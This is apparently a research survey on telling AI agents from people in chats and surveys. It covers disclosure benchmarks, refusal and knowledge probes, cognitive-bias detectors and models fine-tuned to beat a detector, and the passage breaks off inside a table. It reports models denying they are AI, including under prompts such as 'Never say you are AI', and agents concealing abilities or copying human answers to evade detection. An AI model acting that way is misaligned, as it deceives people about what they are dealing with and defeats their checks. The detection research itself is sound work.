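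Such an experiment might need only a few thousand chats. Suppose ordinary questions identify 60% of AIs. If adding a refusal probe raised this to 65%, as the *Human or Not?* figures might suggest, researchers would need about 1,500 chats with AIs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the probe raised it to 75%, about 150 per group would be enough. Researchers would also need chats with people, including people who don't swear, to measure how many more false alarms the probe causes.

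## Benchmarks of trained habits: admitting to be an AI, refusing and obeying

Players in the guessing games chose their own questions, so the results don't show how much any single question helped. In an automated benchmark, a program sends fixed questions to many models, thousands of times and under different instructions. It counts how often each model admits to being an AI, obeys a stranger's command or refuses a request. Most of these benchmarks have no human partners, so they estimate hit rates better than false alarm rates.

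### What people ask when they are suspicious

The UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* is the largest benchmark of whether models admit to being an AI. The researchers first asked 503 people in the UK whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a person or an AI. About 63% had, and nine in ten of those described commercial dealings, mostly customer service. Scams and fake dating profiles rarely came up, so the researchers also collected reports of them from Reddit.

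They turned these reports into short scenes and asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say next to find out whether their conversation partner was an AI. In one scene, "Charlie" from a children's charity texts to suggest a monthly donation, answers almost instantly and reassures the recipient at every hesitation. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in five languages. In 31% of the replies, they asked outright whether the partner was an AI or a human, in 18% they asked about the partner's life or background, and in 11% they asked the partner to do something, such as join a video call. In another 37%, they did not test the partner's identity. Some carried on chatting, while others ended the conversation or asked where Charlie had got their number.

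Only 3% tried to exploit a known weakness of AI, for example by telling Charlie to ignore his instructions and supply a pancake recipe. People with more experience of AI did this less often and asked directly more often. The public would therefore need training to use probes like those in a CIT.

### How often models admit it

The researchers asked 17 text models the direct questions. Each model had a system prompt with a role, such as customer service agent for a bank, but no instruction on whether to admit being an AI. Mistral Large admitted it in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%. Models from the same company could differ widely. GPT-4o admitted it in 13% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 86%. Six models that took spoken questions admitted it in 10% to 57% of cases.

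The wording of the question mattered more than the model. Wording accounted for 26% of the variation in the text results, the scene for 22%, the model for 18% and the language for about 1%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted being an AI only 40% of the time with the least effective wording. After a denial, rephrasing the question is therefore more useful than repeating it. When the researchers ran the same question five times in separate chats, Mistral Large either admitted being an AI every time or failed to every time in 87% of cases. Rephrasing may help less within a single chat, because a model that has just claimed to be human may keep making that claim.

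Models admitted to being an AI least often in the scenes where people most need to know. The average admission rate was 17% in dating scenes and 23% in financial scams, compared with 61% for AI companions, whose users already know they are talking to an AI.

*RealityTest* counts a reply as disclosure only if it clearly admits to being from an AI. In the main evaluation, about 45% of replies did so, 35% claimed to be human and 20% did neither. People are also evasive with strangers, as the Turing test games showed, so an evasive reply may look suspicious even when it comes from a person.

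### One sentence in the system prompt

Someone using an AI to impersonate a human would try to stop it from admitting that it is an AI. To test how well this could work, the researchers varied the system prompts of the three best text models and the three best speech models. These models admitted being an AI in 75% to 91% of cases without a role, and in 52% to 78% with one. Adding "Always stay in character" lowered the rates further, and adding "Never say you are AI" brought them down to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from nearly 90% without a role to below 5% with the latter instruction.

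Longer conversations did not consistently change how often models admitted being an AI. After 20 turns, the same model might admit it more often, less often or equally often, depending on the subject.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found much the same with just 20 questions, all in English. Most of the six text models it tested almost always admitted being an AI when they acted as ordinary assistants. Most did so less than 50% of the time when told that they were a 20-year-old woman called Jane. When the prompt also forbade them to say they were AI, all six admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Admissions stayed below 25% even when the researchers put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" at the start of that same prompt.

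A model may also hide that it is an AI without being told to. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) gave 16 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) a profession and asked how they had acquired their knowledge, how they reasoned and what their limits were. Some models playing a neurosurgeon described medical school and a surgical residency. Only 3.8% of the neurosurgeons' answers to the first question disclosed that they came from an AI. The average over all four questions was 24%, so the last three averaged about 31%. Follow-up questions therefore seem more useful than the first one about background, although the later answers were also counted as disclosures when they only repeated an earlier admission.

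Diep also added single sentences to the neurosurgeon prompt. "Always prioritize honesty" raised admissions only from 23% to 26%, but "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised them to 67%. The models had kept the habit of admitting to being AIs, but whether they did so depended largely on the prompt's wording.

| Share of replies that admitted being an AI | Neutral or no role | Role only | Role and told to hide it |
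|---|---|---|---|
| Diep, 16 open-weight models | 99.8–99.9% | 36% | not tested |
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | almost 100% for most | under 50% for most | below 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, six best models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

People rarely say that they are AIs except as a joke, so an admission is strong evidence. The value of a denial depends on the AI's prompt, which the questioner can't see. Suppose half of all partners are AIs. If AIs admit it 92% of the time, a partner who denies it has a 7% chance of being one. If they admit it 3% of the time, the chance is 49%, so a denial is almost no evidence. The same problem affects any probe that relies on a habit an instruction can override. The probe catches agents whose operators didn't anticipate it, but a partner who passes could be either a person or an agent whose operator did.

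### Making the habit harder to switch off

Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to admit being an AI when someone asks whether they are human, even while playing whatever role the operator gives them, such as a maths tutor or a girlfriend. Developers could do this by training models on prompts that currently make them hide that they are AIs, so that they learn that an operator may change their style but not their honesty about being an AI. Gausen and colleagues also considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any model identify itself. They decided against it, partly because an attacker would know exactly which phrase to train the model to ignore.

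Two laws already require some disclosure. According to *RealityTest*, California's bot law took effect in July 2019, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which covers transparency, took effect on 2 August 2026. Gausen and colleagues point out that such laws give little guidance on what counts as reliable disclosure in a live conversation. A bank may label its chatbot because of these laws, but a scammer will ignore them.

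### Commands that break character

A model's habit of following instructions can also work against its operator, because a questioner can give it commands too. In 2024, Gressel and colleagues tested this on nine leading models playing a car salesman or a tax scammer. They collected 165 "implicit" challenges, which try to make the model drop its role, from research papers and websites. Some hid a command in an encoded string of letters and digits, and others used Zulu, Hmong or Scottish Gaelic. Another 45 challenges, called "explicit", were tasks that people find easy, such as counting letters or saying whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger.

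The implicit challenges exposed the model in 22.9% of cases and the explicit ones in 78.4%. The 22.9% is an average over many methods, some of them weak, and the best combination of tricks exposed a Mistral model 93% of the time. When prompts warned the models about such challenges, overall exposure fell from 43% to 21% for the salesman and from 43% to 29% for the scammer.

Unusually, Gressel and colleagues also tested people, sending the implicit challenges to 41 online workers who played the same roles. Their automatic judge labelled 52% of the workers as AIs, but the researchers read the replies and found that 20 workers had used language models to do the job, answering fluently in Hmong and Zulu or replying in code. Among the rest, the judge misclassified 11% of responses as an AI's, mainly very short ones such as "good" and "sure". Any study that recruits its human comparison group online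 could overestimate false alarms in this way if nobody checks whether the participants used AI.

These trials give a rough likelihood ratio for each kind of challenge. For implicit challenges, it is 0.229/0.11, or about 2.1. In a separate trial, people answered 78% of explicit challenges correctly, so flagging every wrong answer would flag people 22% of the time. That gives a ratio of 0.784/0.22, or about 3.6. Both ratios are far below the CIT's 21.

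No one appears to have published a rerun of these challenges on 2026 models. The explicit challenges have probably lost most of their value, since an agent that can run code will count letters correctly. The original success also came partly from the role the models played. The 2024 models did better on the same tasks when their system prompt asked only for correct answers, so playing a salesman seems to have made them less accurate. Challenges that rely on obedience have kept working for longer. Most models still followed the hidden text in the ICML trials, but they had no instructions to watch for it.

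### How often models refuse

Refusal probes need requests that models decline and people don't. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured refusals by six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. They refused 60% to 98% of harmful requests, depending on the model. They refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the questions in XSTest, an older set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. On FalseReject, a harder set of the same kind, they refused 15% to 45%.

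A refusal probe needs a request that models refuse and people don't, which is hard to find. Most people would also decline to help a stranger commit a crime, and a model will explain how to stop a computer program. Softening the request doesn't help either, because the model then tends to answer it. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that a model sometimes refused, and rewrote each one as a request to explain the same topic. The model never refused 263 of the rewritten requests.

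One set of questions in the study is closer to what a questioner needs. Each asks for an opinion on which one institution most deserves some accusation. A question of this type would be "Which airline is the most dishonest?", which many people would readily answer. Nine models named an institution in only 4% to 59% of cases when the question opened the chat, and in 0% to 41% when they had first answered a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution.

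A questioner could add rough control items by also asking for the friendliest airline and the most punctual one. Someone who never flies would skip all three questions, while a model might refuse only the accusatory one. But a cautious person might do the same, and no one has measured how many would. None of the models Jordan tested was pretending to be a person. Jordan also kept only questions that one of them, Claude Opus 5, had refused at least once, so ordinary opinion questions would produce fewer refusals.

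*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has better controls. It contains 47 sets of three requests about designing or analysing proteins. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the protein changes. The first is a harmless human protein, the second comes from a dangerous germ, and the third is either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated germs. Few laypeople could tell which request was the sensitive one.

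The 19 models refused anywhere from under 1% to about 95% of these requests, but a CIT depends on the gap between the versions. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall rate, 94.9%, so it must have refused at least 85% of the harmless versions too, and its refusals would reveal little about what it recognised. Grok 4.20 came seventh overall but showed the largest gap, refusing the most sensitive versions 79 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. But the sets would work only on an impersonator that claims to be a biologist. One posing as a nurse from Leeds could say "no idea" to all three versions, as most real nurses would.

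### Choosing a model that doesn't refuse

An operator can avoid most refusals by choosing a different model. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, and sent each to every model five times. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. Further training can also remove refusals from open-weight models.

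System prompts also affect refusal rates, though less for some companies' models. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. This is probably because Anthropic's servers produce some of the refusals. On the 15 requests, every refusal by an Anthropic model came from a filter outside the model. An operator can't override such a filter with instructions, so these refusals are harder to prevent than an admission of being an AI. But the operator's own software can detect a blocked reply and send a message such as "lol what" instead.

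Playing a role can make refusals more common. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open-weight models to carry out harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was, while posing as a member of a social group. On the rating task, the models refused 15% of the time on average, ranging from 0% to 87%. Qwen1.5-32B never refused this task without a persona but refused it 17% of the time with one. Refusal rates also varied by persona. Across the tasks, models refused about 15% of the time when posing as a Black person and 4% when posing as an able-bodied person.

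A persona can therefore suppress one trained habit and trigger another. An operator who gives an agent a religion or ethnicity to make it more believable may accidentally make it more likely to refuse. Such refusals seem to be getting rarer in some model families, since the newer Llama and Qwen models in the study almost never refused. But the second generation of Google's Gemma models refused more than the first.

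### Why compliance is the weaker evidence

A refusal is weak evidence that a partner is an AI, because people refuse things as well. Compliance is even weaker evidence that a partner is human, because an operator can arrange it. Suppose people refuse a certain request 20% of the time. Half of the AIs are careless and refuse it 60% of the time, while the other half have better-prepared operators and refuse it 5% of the time. The average for AIs is then 32.5%, and the two likelihood ratios are:

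refusal, in favour of an AI: 0.325 / 0.20 ≈ 1.6

compliance, in favour of a human: 0.80 / 0.675 ≈ 1.2

If half of all partners are AIs, a refusal raises the chance that a partner is an AI from 50% to 62%, and compliance raises the chance that the partner is human to 54%.

These ratios depend on the share of operators who are careless, which will probably shrink once a probe becomes known. If every operator were well prepared, a refusal would be evidence of a human, much as a swear word could be evidence of a bot in the earlier example.

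## Questions a person could not answer, or would get wrong in a human way

An operator who expects refusal probes can choose a model that rarely refuses, but every capable model knows things that most people don't. An agent posing as a nurse from Leeds has to hide this knowledge whenever a question asks for it, much as a burglar has to hide that he recognises the stolen ring. Questions that test for this knowledge are therefore the probes most similar to the CIT.

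### Tasks from 2023

In *Bot or Human?*, Wang and colleagues looked for single questions that would tell a chatbot from a person, and tried them on six models and ten people. They expected memorisation and multiplication to be too hard for people. The memorisation questions required listing at least 95% of the items in a large category or recalling an obscure fact, such as the weight in grams of the world's heaviest lemon. The multiplication questions used two four-digit numbers, and any answer within 10% counted as correct. The models got 93% to 99% of the memorisation questions and 95% to 100% of the multiplications right, compared with 6% and 2% for people.

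GPT-4 scored 99% on both tests, which would give likelihood ratios of roughly 17 and 50. But each human percentage comes from only ten people answering ten questions each, with ten seconds per question. Even someone who knows all fifty state capitals can't type them in ten seconds. Anyone who thought of rounding could have passed the multiplication test, since 4,800 × 4,000 is within 1% of 4,812 × 3,977. With more time, more people would work out the answer or look it up. The models also hadn't been asked to pose as human, so their scores don't show whether they would hide these abilities if they were.

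The other tasks were easy for people and hard for the models of the time. They included counting letters, spelling a word after swapping some of its letters, making random changes to a string of digits, counting islands on a small map and recognising pictures made of typed characters. People scored between 94% and 100%. GPT-4 scored 21% on counting letters and below 10% on the spelling, digit and island tasks. When the researchers told it to write a program for each task, it scored 100% on all four and still failed only on the typed pictures.

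Agents now write and run code without anyone suggesting it, so the first four tasks have lost their value. The pictures have probably lost much of theirs too, since an agent that works from screenshots sees a cat drawn in typed characters as a picture of a cat. Schug and Lake (2026) note in *Are they human?* that agents can now solve many of the simple challenges that used to expose machines. The tasks that are too hard for people remain more useful because newer models know even more, but they expose an agent only if it shows what it knows.

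### An agent with instructions to hide its abilities

In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, take a survey 100 times. The survey included three "reverse shibboleths", questions that an AI can answer but most people can't. Operator answered two of them correctly every time. The third asked for a short program in FORTRAN. Operator wrote a correct one in 97 runs and said in the other three that it didn't know the language.

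Operator also claimed to be human every time the question came up in the survey, although none of its prompts told it to lie. Yet it openly displayed a skill that few people have, so a model that lies about being an AI does not necessarily hide its abilities.

Westwood told his survey agent to do both. He asked it six reverse shibboleths, each under 300 personas, and it declined to answer 97.7% of the time.

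| Task | Share of personas that declined |
|---|---|
| Write FORTRAN code | 100% |
| Quote the Constitution exactly | 100% |
| Describe the weather in Chicago in 1978 | 100% |
| Translate something into Mandarin | 99.7% |
| Answer an anatomy question | 98% |
| Solve a calculus problem | 88.3% |

The few attempts to answer came mostly from personas with a postgraduate degree. When the agent declined, it varied its wording to suit the persona's education, so a questioner couldn't have spotted it by a stock phrase. When the survey asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time, as did seven of nine other models.

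The 97.7% is impressive, but Westwood had developed the prompt on questions of this kind. He revised it repeatedly using two sets of questions, one designed to detect superhuman answers and the other open-ended, and locked it once the agent did acceptably well on them. The figure therefore shows how well an agent can evade a type of probe that its operator has prepared for. It took no fine-tuning, only general instructions. How often the same agent would conceal an ability that Westwood hadn't thought about is a different question, and Operator's FORTRAN programs suggest that an unprepared agent may conceal very little. (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger to surveys, but that dispute concerns more than how well his agent hides.)

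### When everyone says no

Westwood's agent may have declined too uniformly. A few real people can write FORTRAN, and some of them would if asked. If 3% of adults could and would, the chance that 300 people would all decline is 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 0.01%. If only 1% could and would, the chance is about 5%.

A survey company that looks at hundreds of accounts together could therefore find a group suspicious because nobody in it has an unusual skill. Martherus and colleagues noticed a similar lack of variety in Operator's ordinary answers. More than 80% of the ZIP codes it gave were 90210, 10001 or 90001, which belong to Beverly Hills, the area around Madison Square Garden and downtown Los Angeles. When it named a favourite ice cream, it nearly always chose a flavour like vanilla or chocolate. None of these answers is odd from one person, but a hundred people would give a wider range.

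Even if an impersonator refuses more uniformly than people do, one refusal is almost no evidence about a single chat partner. If 97% of people decline to write FORTRAN and an impersonator always declines, the impersonator is only 1.03 times (1/0.97) as likely as a person to refuse. To learn more from one partner, the questioner needs a request that most people would at least attempt.

In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) built a detector from eleven short questions about judgement and preference. One asked whether a government that cuts university funding should leave the universities to lower teachers' salaries or raise tuition fees. When they ran Westwood's agent on these questions, 84 of its 200 personas answered "I don't know" at least once. None of the 914 people in the study did, though a survey form that asks for a number or a choice gives people little encouragement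 to say they don't know.

Westwood's prompt allowed the agent to answer "I don't know", presumably to help it hide its abilities, but the agent also gave this answer to questions that anyone can answer. Zero out of 914 is consistent with a human rate of up to about 0.3% on such questions. If the rate is below that, the likelihood ratio is above 100. However, the sign was easy to remove. Dgani and colleagues deleted the option from the prompt to make their test harder, then collected the answers again.

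The question about tuition fees also tested for refusals, though it wasn't designed to. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had no persona, discussed the dilemma instead of choosing an option in 90% of first attempts, while all 914 people chose one. Dgani and colleagues report such evasions only for Gemini, and an instruction to pick a side might well stop them. Still, the question is much more suitable than asking a stranger for a swear word, because it doesn't make polite people hesitate.

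### How people handle the same tasks

Neither Westwood nor Martherus and colleagues gave their reverse shibboleths to people for comparison. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide some of this data in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tested 211 people in person on a survey with 12 checks for AI, including a multi-part reverse shibboleth. Only three people (1.4%) failed that check.

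Commercial agents failed the test more than 40% of the time, even though they were instructed not to reveal superhuman abilities. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 28, somewhat better than the CIT's 21 on people. But only three humans failed, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 4%, which would lower the ratio to about 10. The human participants also took the survey in front of research assistants. People at home may look up an answer or paste one in, and a detector might then mistake them for machines.

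In the same comparison, more than 16% of people failed certain tests, so a researcher who had tried those tests only on agents could have mistaken many real participants for agents.

These data show how often people display an ability they supposedly lack. To judge an agent that declines everything, a questioner would also need to know how people decline. Some will joke, some will start and give up, and some will half remember the beginning of the Constitution from school. Researchers would need to collect full replies from people with different levels of schooling and different first languages. The replies would need to come from the setting where the test will be used, because people chatting for fun may try less hard than people filling in a paid survey.

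Tasks of increasing difficulty would make the comparison more informative. A questioner might ask for 6 × 7, then 12 × 15, then 37 × 24 and finally 483 × 769. Most people will answer the first, and many will try the third, perhaps with a small error. An agent told to seem limited could give up too early, answer too many, or make mistakes that people don't. The easier problems act as rough controls, because someone who dislikes arithmetic will probably decline those as well. A forced-choice test goes further by not accepting "I don't know" as an answer.

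### Acting less able

Westwood's agent did not always decline to answer. When asked for the capitals of all fifty states, it got 74.8% right on average. Westwood considers this unrealistically high for ordinary respondents and a possible giveaway. He had no human sample to confirm this, but the score is hard to reconcile with an agent trying to hide what it knows.

The agent adjusted its answers to its personas' education. Personas with a postgraduate degree got 95.5% of the capitals right, and those who hadn't finished high school got 30.0%. It is reasonable that better-educated personas knew more, but the scores could still be too high or too low. Anyone who wanted to use this test would need scores from real people at each level of education for comparison.

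Personas also named the capital of their own state more often than other capitals, as real people might, but they were right only 90.7% of the time. If nearly everyone in Texas knows that the capital is Austin, a self-described Texan who doesn't know it would be more suspicious than one who knows all fifty state capitals. A questioner can therefore look for both ignorance and knowledge that don't fit the persona's story.

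The agent's answers to personality tests were also a little too neat. On a questionnaire about how much someone enjoys thinking, they had an alpha, a measure of how well answers to related items agree, of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The agent's answer to one item therefore nearly determined its answers to the rest. On another questionnaire, about wanting to see society thrown into chaos, the average score was 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, and there were two items that no persona endorsed.

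Westwood suspects that safety training caused the second result. He found that a simple change to the prompt corrected it, but he kept the original prompt to avoid tuning it to the results. He notes that a pacifist might also reject every item, so the evidence is again much stronger for a group of accounts than for a single account.

Models given only a persona may not lower their performance at all. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) gave three models 28 maths questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each model answered as 15 people from poorer, middle-income or richer backgrounds, under test conditions ranging from ideal to difficult. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every question right, whichever person they played. A student who gets 95% of such questions right would get all 28 right only about a quarter of the time.

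Claude Sonnet 4.5's poorer personas got 95% right and its richer ones 91%, whereas richer students score higher on average on the real exam. With so few personas, this difference might have been chance, so Suresh repeated the experiment with 45 personas and 54 questions. The poorer personas did better again.

All the models could repeat their persona's name, so they had not lost track of the persona. They also gave different answers for richer and poorer personas when asked about taking risks, buying a car or spending unexpected money, with an average effect between *d* = 0.52 and 0.58. The persona therefore affected the preferences the models stated, but had little effect on their answers to questions with a right answer.

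Westwood's agent lowered its scores, unlike most of Suresh's models, probably because Westwood's prompt asked for human limitations. A model told only that it is a student from a poor family has to estimate how many questions that student would get wrong, and Suresh suggests that training for correct answers overrides the persona. If so, a maths question should catch a careless grade one impersonator more often than an agent like Westwood's.

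Flagging anyone who comes from a poor family and is good at maths would be unfair and inaccurate. A questioner would do better to compare the answers with what the partner has said about their own abilities, for example that they failed maths at school and use a calculator for restaurant bills. Even then, people exaggerate how bad they are at maths, so the questioner would need to know how often they do.

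### Remembering too well

An agent asked for FORTRAN code can tell that it is being tested. A memory task can look harmless, and "I don't know" is a strange response to it. In a serial recall task, the participant sees a list of items and then repeats them in order. People start making mistakes once the list is longer than a handful of items. They tend to remember the beginning and the end better than the middle, and they often swap neighbouring items.

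A language model can usually copy the list from its input. To pass as a person, it has to make the same kinds of mistakes as a person, in the same places and about as often. Schug and Lake used this task with a cognitive model, a mathematical description of how people arrive at their answers, including wrong ones. They could distinguish online participants from language models even when they had instructed the models to imitate the limits of human memory.

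This is a harder test of concealment than Westwood's, because declining takes much less skill than failing convincingly. A model may be trained on text saying that people remember about seven items and still be unable to reproduce the errors this limit causes. An instruction such as "remember only seven items" could make it fail too regularly, by getting the first seven right and the rest wrong.

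The test would be difficult to run in an ordinary text chat. A survey page can remove the list before asking people to recall it, but in a chat window anybody can scroll up and read it again, so a perfect answer wouldn't be evidence of a machine. The questioner would need disappearing messages or a voice call, and even then a human partner could still write the list down.

Some memory tasks also separate people from models less well than one might expect. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tried several classic experiments on models. In one, the participant studies a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later has to say whether "sleep" was on it. People often remember seeing "sleep" even though it was not on the list. The models made similar types of error, but they were more accurate than people and less easily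 confused by related material. A test that checked only whether human-like errors occurred would therefore miss the models, but a test that counted the errors might detect them.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports even more human-like results on the n-back task. The participant sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. With two steps, the third letter in K, T, K is a match. All 15 open models tested got worse as the number of steps increased. Their median sensitivity, measured on the same scale as *d*, fell from 2.57 at one step to 0.52 at six. For a participant who favors neither answer, this is a drop from 90% correct to 60%.

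Like people, the models often mistook near misses for matches. In the two-step version, they wrongly reported a match for 79% of letters that matched one step too early or too late, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better. Even so, an operator running a small model on a home computer might pass an n-back test without trying to make the model imitate people. Serial recall is probably more revealing because a model can do it by copying, whereas the n-back task requires keeping track of positions.

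### Eleven questions about judgement

Dgani and colleagues designed their detector to pick up many small differences at once. Its eleven questions come from research on cognitive biases, the regular ways people's judgement departs from logic or probability. One question is how many committees of two people a group of ten can form. A model can easily calculate the answer, 45, but most people would have to guess or spend some time on it. In another, a roulette wheel with two colours has produced red once and then blue four times, and the respondent has to give the next colour. Others are about preferences, such as whether to accept a certain loss of $800 or an 85% chance of losing $1,000.

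The detector is a random forest, a standard program that combines the votes of many simple decision rules. It learned which combinations of answers were more common among people and which among models, without using response times or other clues. It doesn't mark anyone as biased or unbiased. For some questions it couldn't, because psychologists find the bias by giving two groups different wordings and comparing their answers, and Dgani and colleagues used only one wording.

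The human answers came from 914 participants recruited through Prolific. The AI answers came from 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and from Westwood's agent. The program learned from 12 of these 13 systems and was then tested on the one it had not seen, with each system left out in turn. The AUC averaged 0.993 and was at least 0.982 for every system, including 0.983 for Westwood's agent.

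Three questions did as well as eleven by this measure, but the AUC hides small differences in false alarms. In a stricter test, the program learned only from older models made by other companies and then had to detect the three newest ones. With the cutoff set to catch 95% of the AI answers, the false alarm rates were:

| Questions used | All 13 systems | Three newest models, no earlier model from the same company |
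|---|---|---|
| Eleven | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Best five | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Best three | 1.9% | 2.9% |

With all eleven questions, the likelihood ratio is about 73 in the main test and 36 in the stricter one. On the forum where one chat in a hundred is with an AI, 42% of flags would be right at the higher ratio and 27% at the lower, compared with 17% for a probe as accurate as the CIT. A moderator should still not ban anyone on this evidence alone, but it would be a good reason to look more closely.

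One advantage of these questions over a reverse shibboleth is that an agent has more trouble telling which answer would give it away. An agent asked for FORTRAN can see which response would expose it, but it is much less obvious which colour a machine would predict at roulette, or how a person with no interest in mathematics would count committees. Declining doesn't help either, as Westwood's agent showed.

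Unlike a CIT, the method has no control items, so its false alarm rate depends on the people in the sample. All participants spoke English as a first language, had completed at least 20 tasks on Prolific and had an approval rate of at least 95%. Someone who learned English as an adult might interpret the questions differently, and someone who teaches statistics might answer them more like a model. Dgani and colleagues also excluded 86 of their original 1,000 participants, including 29 who failed an attention check and 43 who took longer than 15 minutes, but a moderator would encounter distracted people like these too. Some participants may also have secretly used AI, which would make the detector look worse than it is.

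Choosing the cutoff is also difficult, because a moderator can find the one that catches 95% of a model's answers only by testing that model. If she faces an unknown agent, she has to set the cutoff beforehand and may catch more or less than 95%. She can at least choose the false alarm rate for people like those in the sample.

### What the agents had not prepared for

The AUC of 0.993 comes mostly from 12 models that answered each question separately and without a persona. Dgani and colleagues then assembled the answers into sets of eleven. They collected new answers from the three newest models and took the other nine models' answers from an earlier study. Westwood's agent was the only system that tried to pass as human, and its prompt came from a study with different questions. Nobody had trained any of the 13 systems to pass these questions or evade this detector.

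In Westwood's own experiment, by contrast, the agent had a prompt developed for the type of probe it faced. It declined nearly all reverse shibboleths, but the detector could usually recognise it from its answers to the eleven questions taken together. The difference may come partly from the questions, since characteristic errors are harder to fake than ignorance, and partly from preparation. The two experiments do not show how much each contributed.

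An operator who knew the eleven questions could collect answers from a few hundred people and have each agent repeat one person's complete set, without needing to train a model. A detector that sees only the answers could not tell the copy from the original. Dgani and colleagues suggest rotating questions from a larger pool and changing their wording. Stored sets would then be useless, and the agent would have to produce human-like answers to questions it hadn't seen.

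Data for training a model to answer as people do already exists. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* describes Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Researchers used it to fine-tune a language model, Centaur, to predict what people would choose. They built Centaur to study the mind, not to evade detectors. If it did learn a shortcut, as the paper's title suggests, its human-like choices may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Rmus and colleagues tested a similar idea more directly by training models on human behaviour and then trying to detect them with 30 tasks.

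## What happens when a model is trained to pass

Most of the agents described so far had, at most, a prompt that warned them about trick questions. Rmus and colleagues built a detector that could tell people from AI agents, fine-tuned models to beat it, and measured how well it still worked.

### Thirty short tasks

The detector uses a battery of 30 tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, each taking less than a minute. In the Stroop task, for example, the participant names the ink colour of a word, which is harder when the word names a different colour. Rmus and colleagues gave the battery to 97 people from Prolific and ran three agents through it 50 times each. The agents, which used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw screenshots of the same web pages as the people and chose what to click.

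The researchers recorded each participant's result on a task, such as accuracy or points won. They also recorded process features, which describe how the participant got that result. One such feature is how often a player repeats a choice that has just been rewarded.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' results did not differ significantly from people's. On these tasks, a classifier given only the results had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, but one given the process features averaged 0.88. On the other 17 tasks, the averages were 0.80 for results and 0.87 for process features.

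Agents can match people's results on a task while going about it differently. On CAPTCHAs, the tests in which a website visitor clicks every picture of a traffic light, the agents did about as well as people, but they clicked the pictures in a different order and changed direction across the grid at a different rate.

Unlike refusal probes, some process features largely control for carelessness. In the Stroop task, one such feature is the difference in accuracy between words that match their ink colour and words that don't. A careless person makes mistakes on both kinds, so the effect of carelessness largely cancels out, much as the effect of nervousness does in a CIT.

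An AUC of 0.88 still leaves many errors. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a cutoff that flags 4% of people would catch only 46% of agents. The researchers later combined three tasks in one classifier, which ought to help because features from different tasks were mostly weakly correlated. Its AUC was just 0.89, though it also had to recognise five additional models.

### Imitating choices or matching averages

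For the training experiments, Rmus and colleagues used three tasks that can be written as text. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws ten times from four decks of cards, two of which are less risky than the others. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. In the third task, the player pays to uncover numbers before guessing which of two rows has the higher average.

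The researchers trained five open models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters in the two ways described in the first section. Action imitation, which teaches only individual human choices, can leave small errors at every step that add up to an unusual pattern over a whole session.

Feature matching adds the penalty for such patterns. Training tries to minimise

L = L_CE + λ Σ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)², summing over the features k

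L_CE is the penalty for predicting individual human choices badly. For each feature, fₖ is the model's value over a whole session, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation among people. The weight wₖ sets how much each feature matters, and λ sets how much the features together matter compared with L_CE.

Suppose the model is playing the card game and has just drawn from deck C. For its next draw, it gives deck A a probability of 0.15, B 0.10, C 0.30 and D 0.45. One feature, "stickiness", is the tendency to choose the same deck again, which for this draw is the probability of C, 0.30. Another is the preference for the less risky decks, C and D, which is 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75. The program then picks a deck at random using these probabilities, gives the model the resulting win or loss, and repeats the calculation for the next draw.

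At the end of the session, the program averages each feature over the draws. If people had an average stickiness of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10 (made-up figures), a model that averaged 0.30 would be one standard deviation off and get a penalty of 1. A model that averaged 0.20 would get a penalty of 4. Training then adjusts the model to reduce these penalties.

### How often the trained models passed

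To see whether the training worked, the researchers measured each model's fool rate, the share of its sessions that a classifier labelled human. The classifier had learned to distinguish the 97 people from untrained models. The researchers also tested Centaur, the model fine-tuned on human decisions, without training it any further.

| Model | Fool rate on the main features | On withheld features of the same task | On a different task |
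|---|---|---|---|
| Three commercial agents | 0–7.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Five open models before training | 3.4–18.4% | not reported | not reported |
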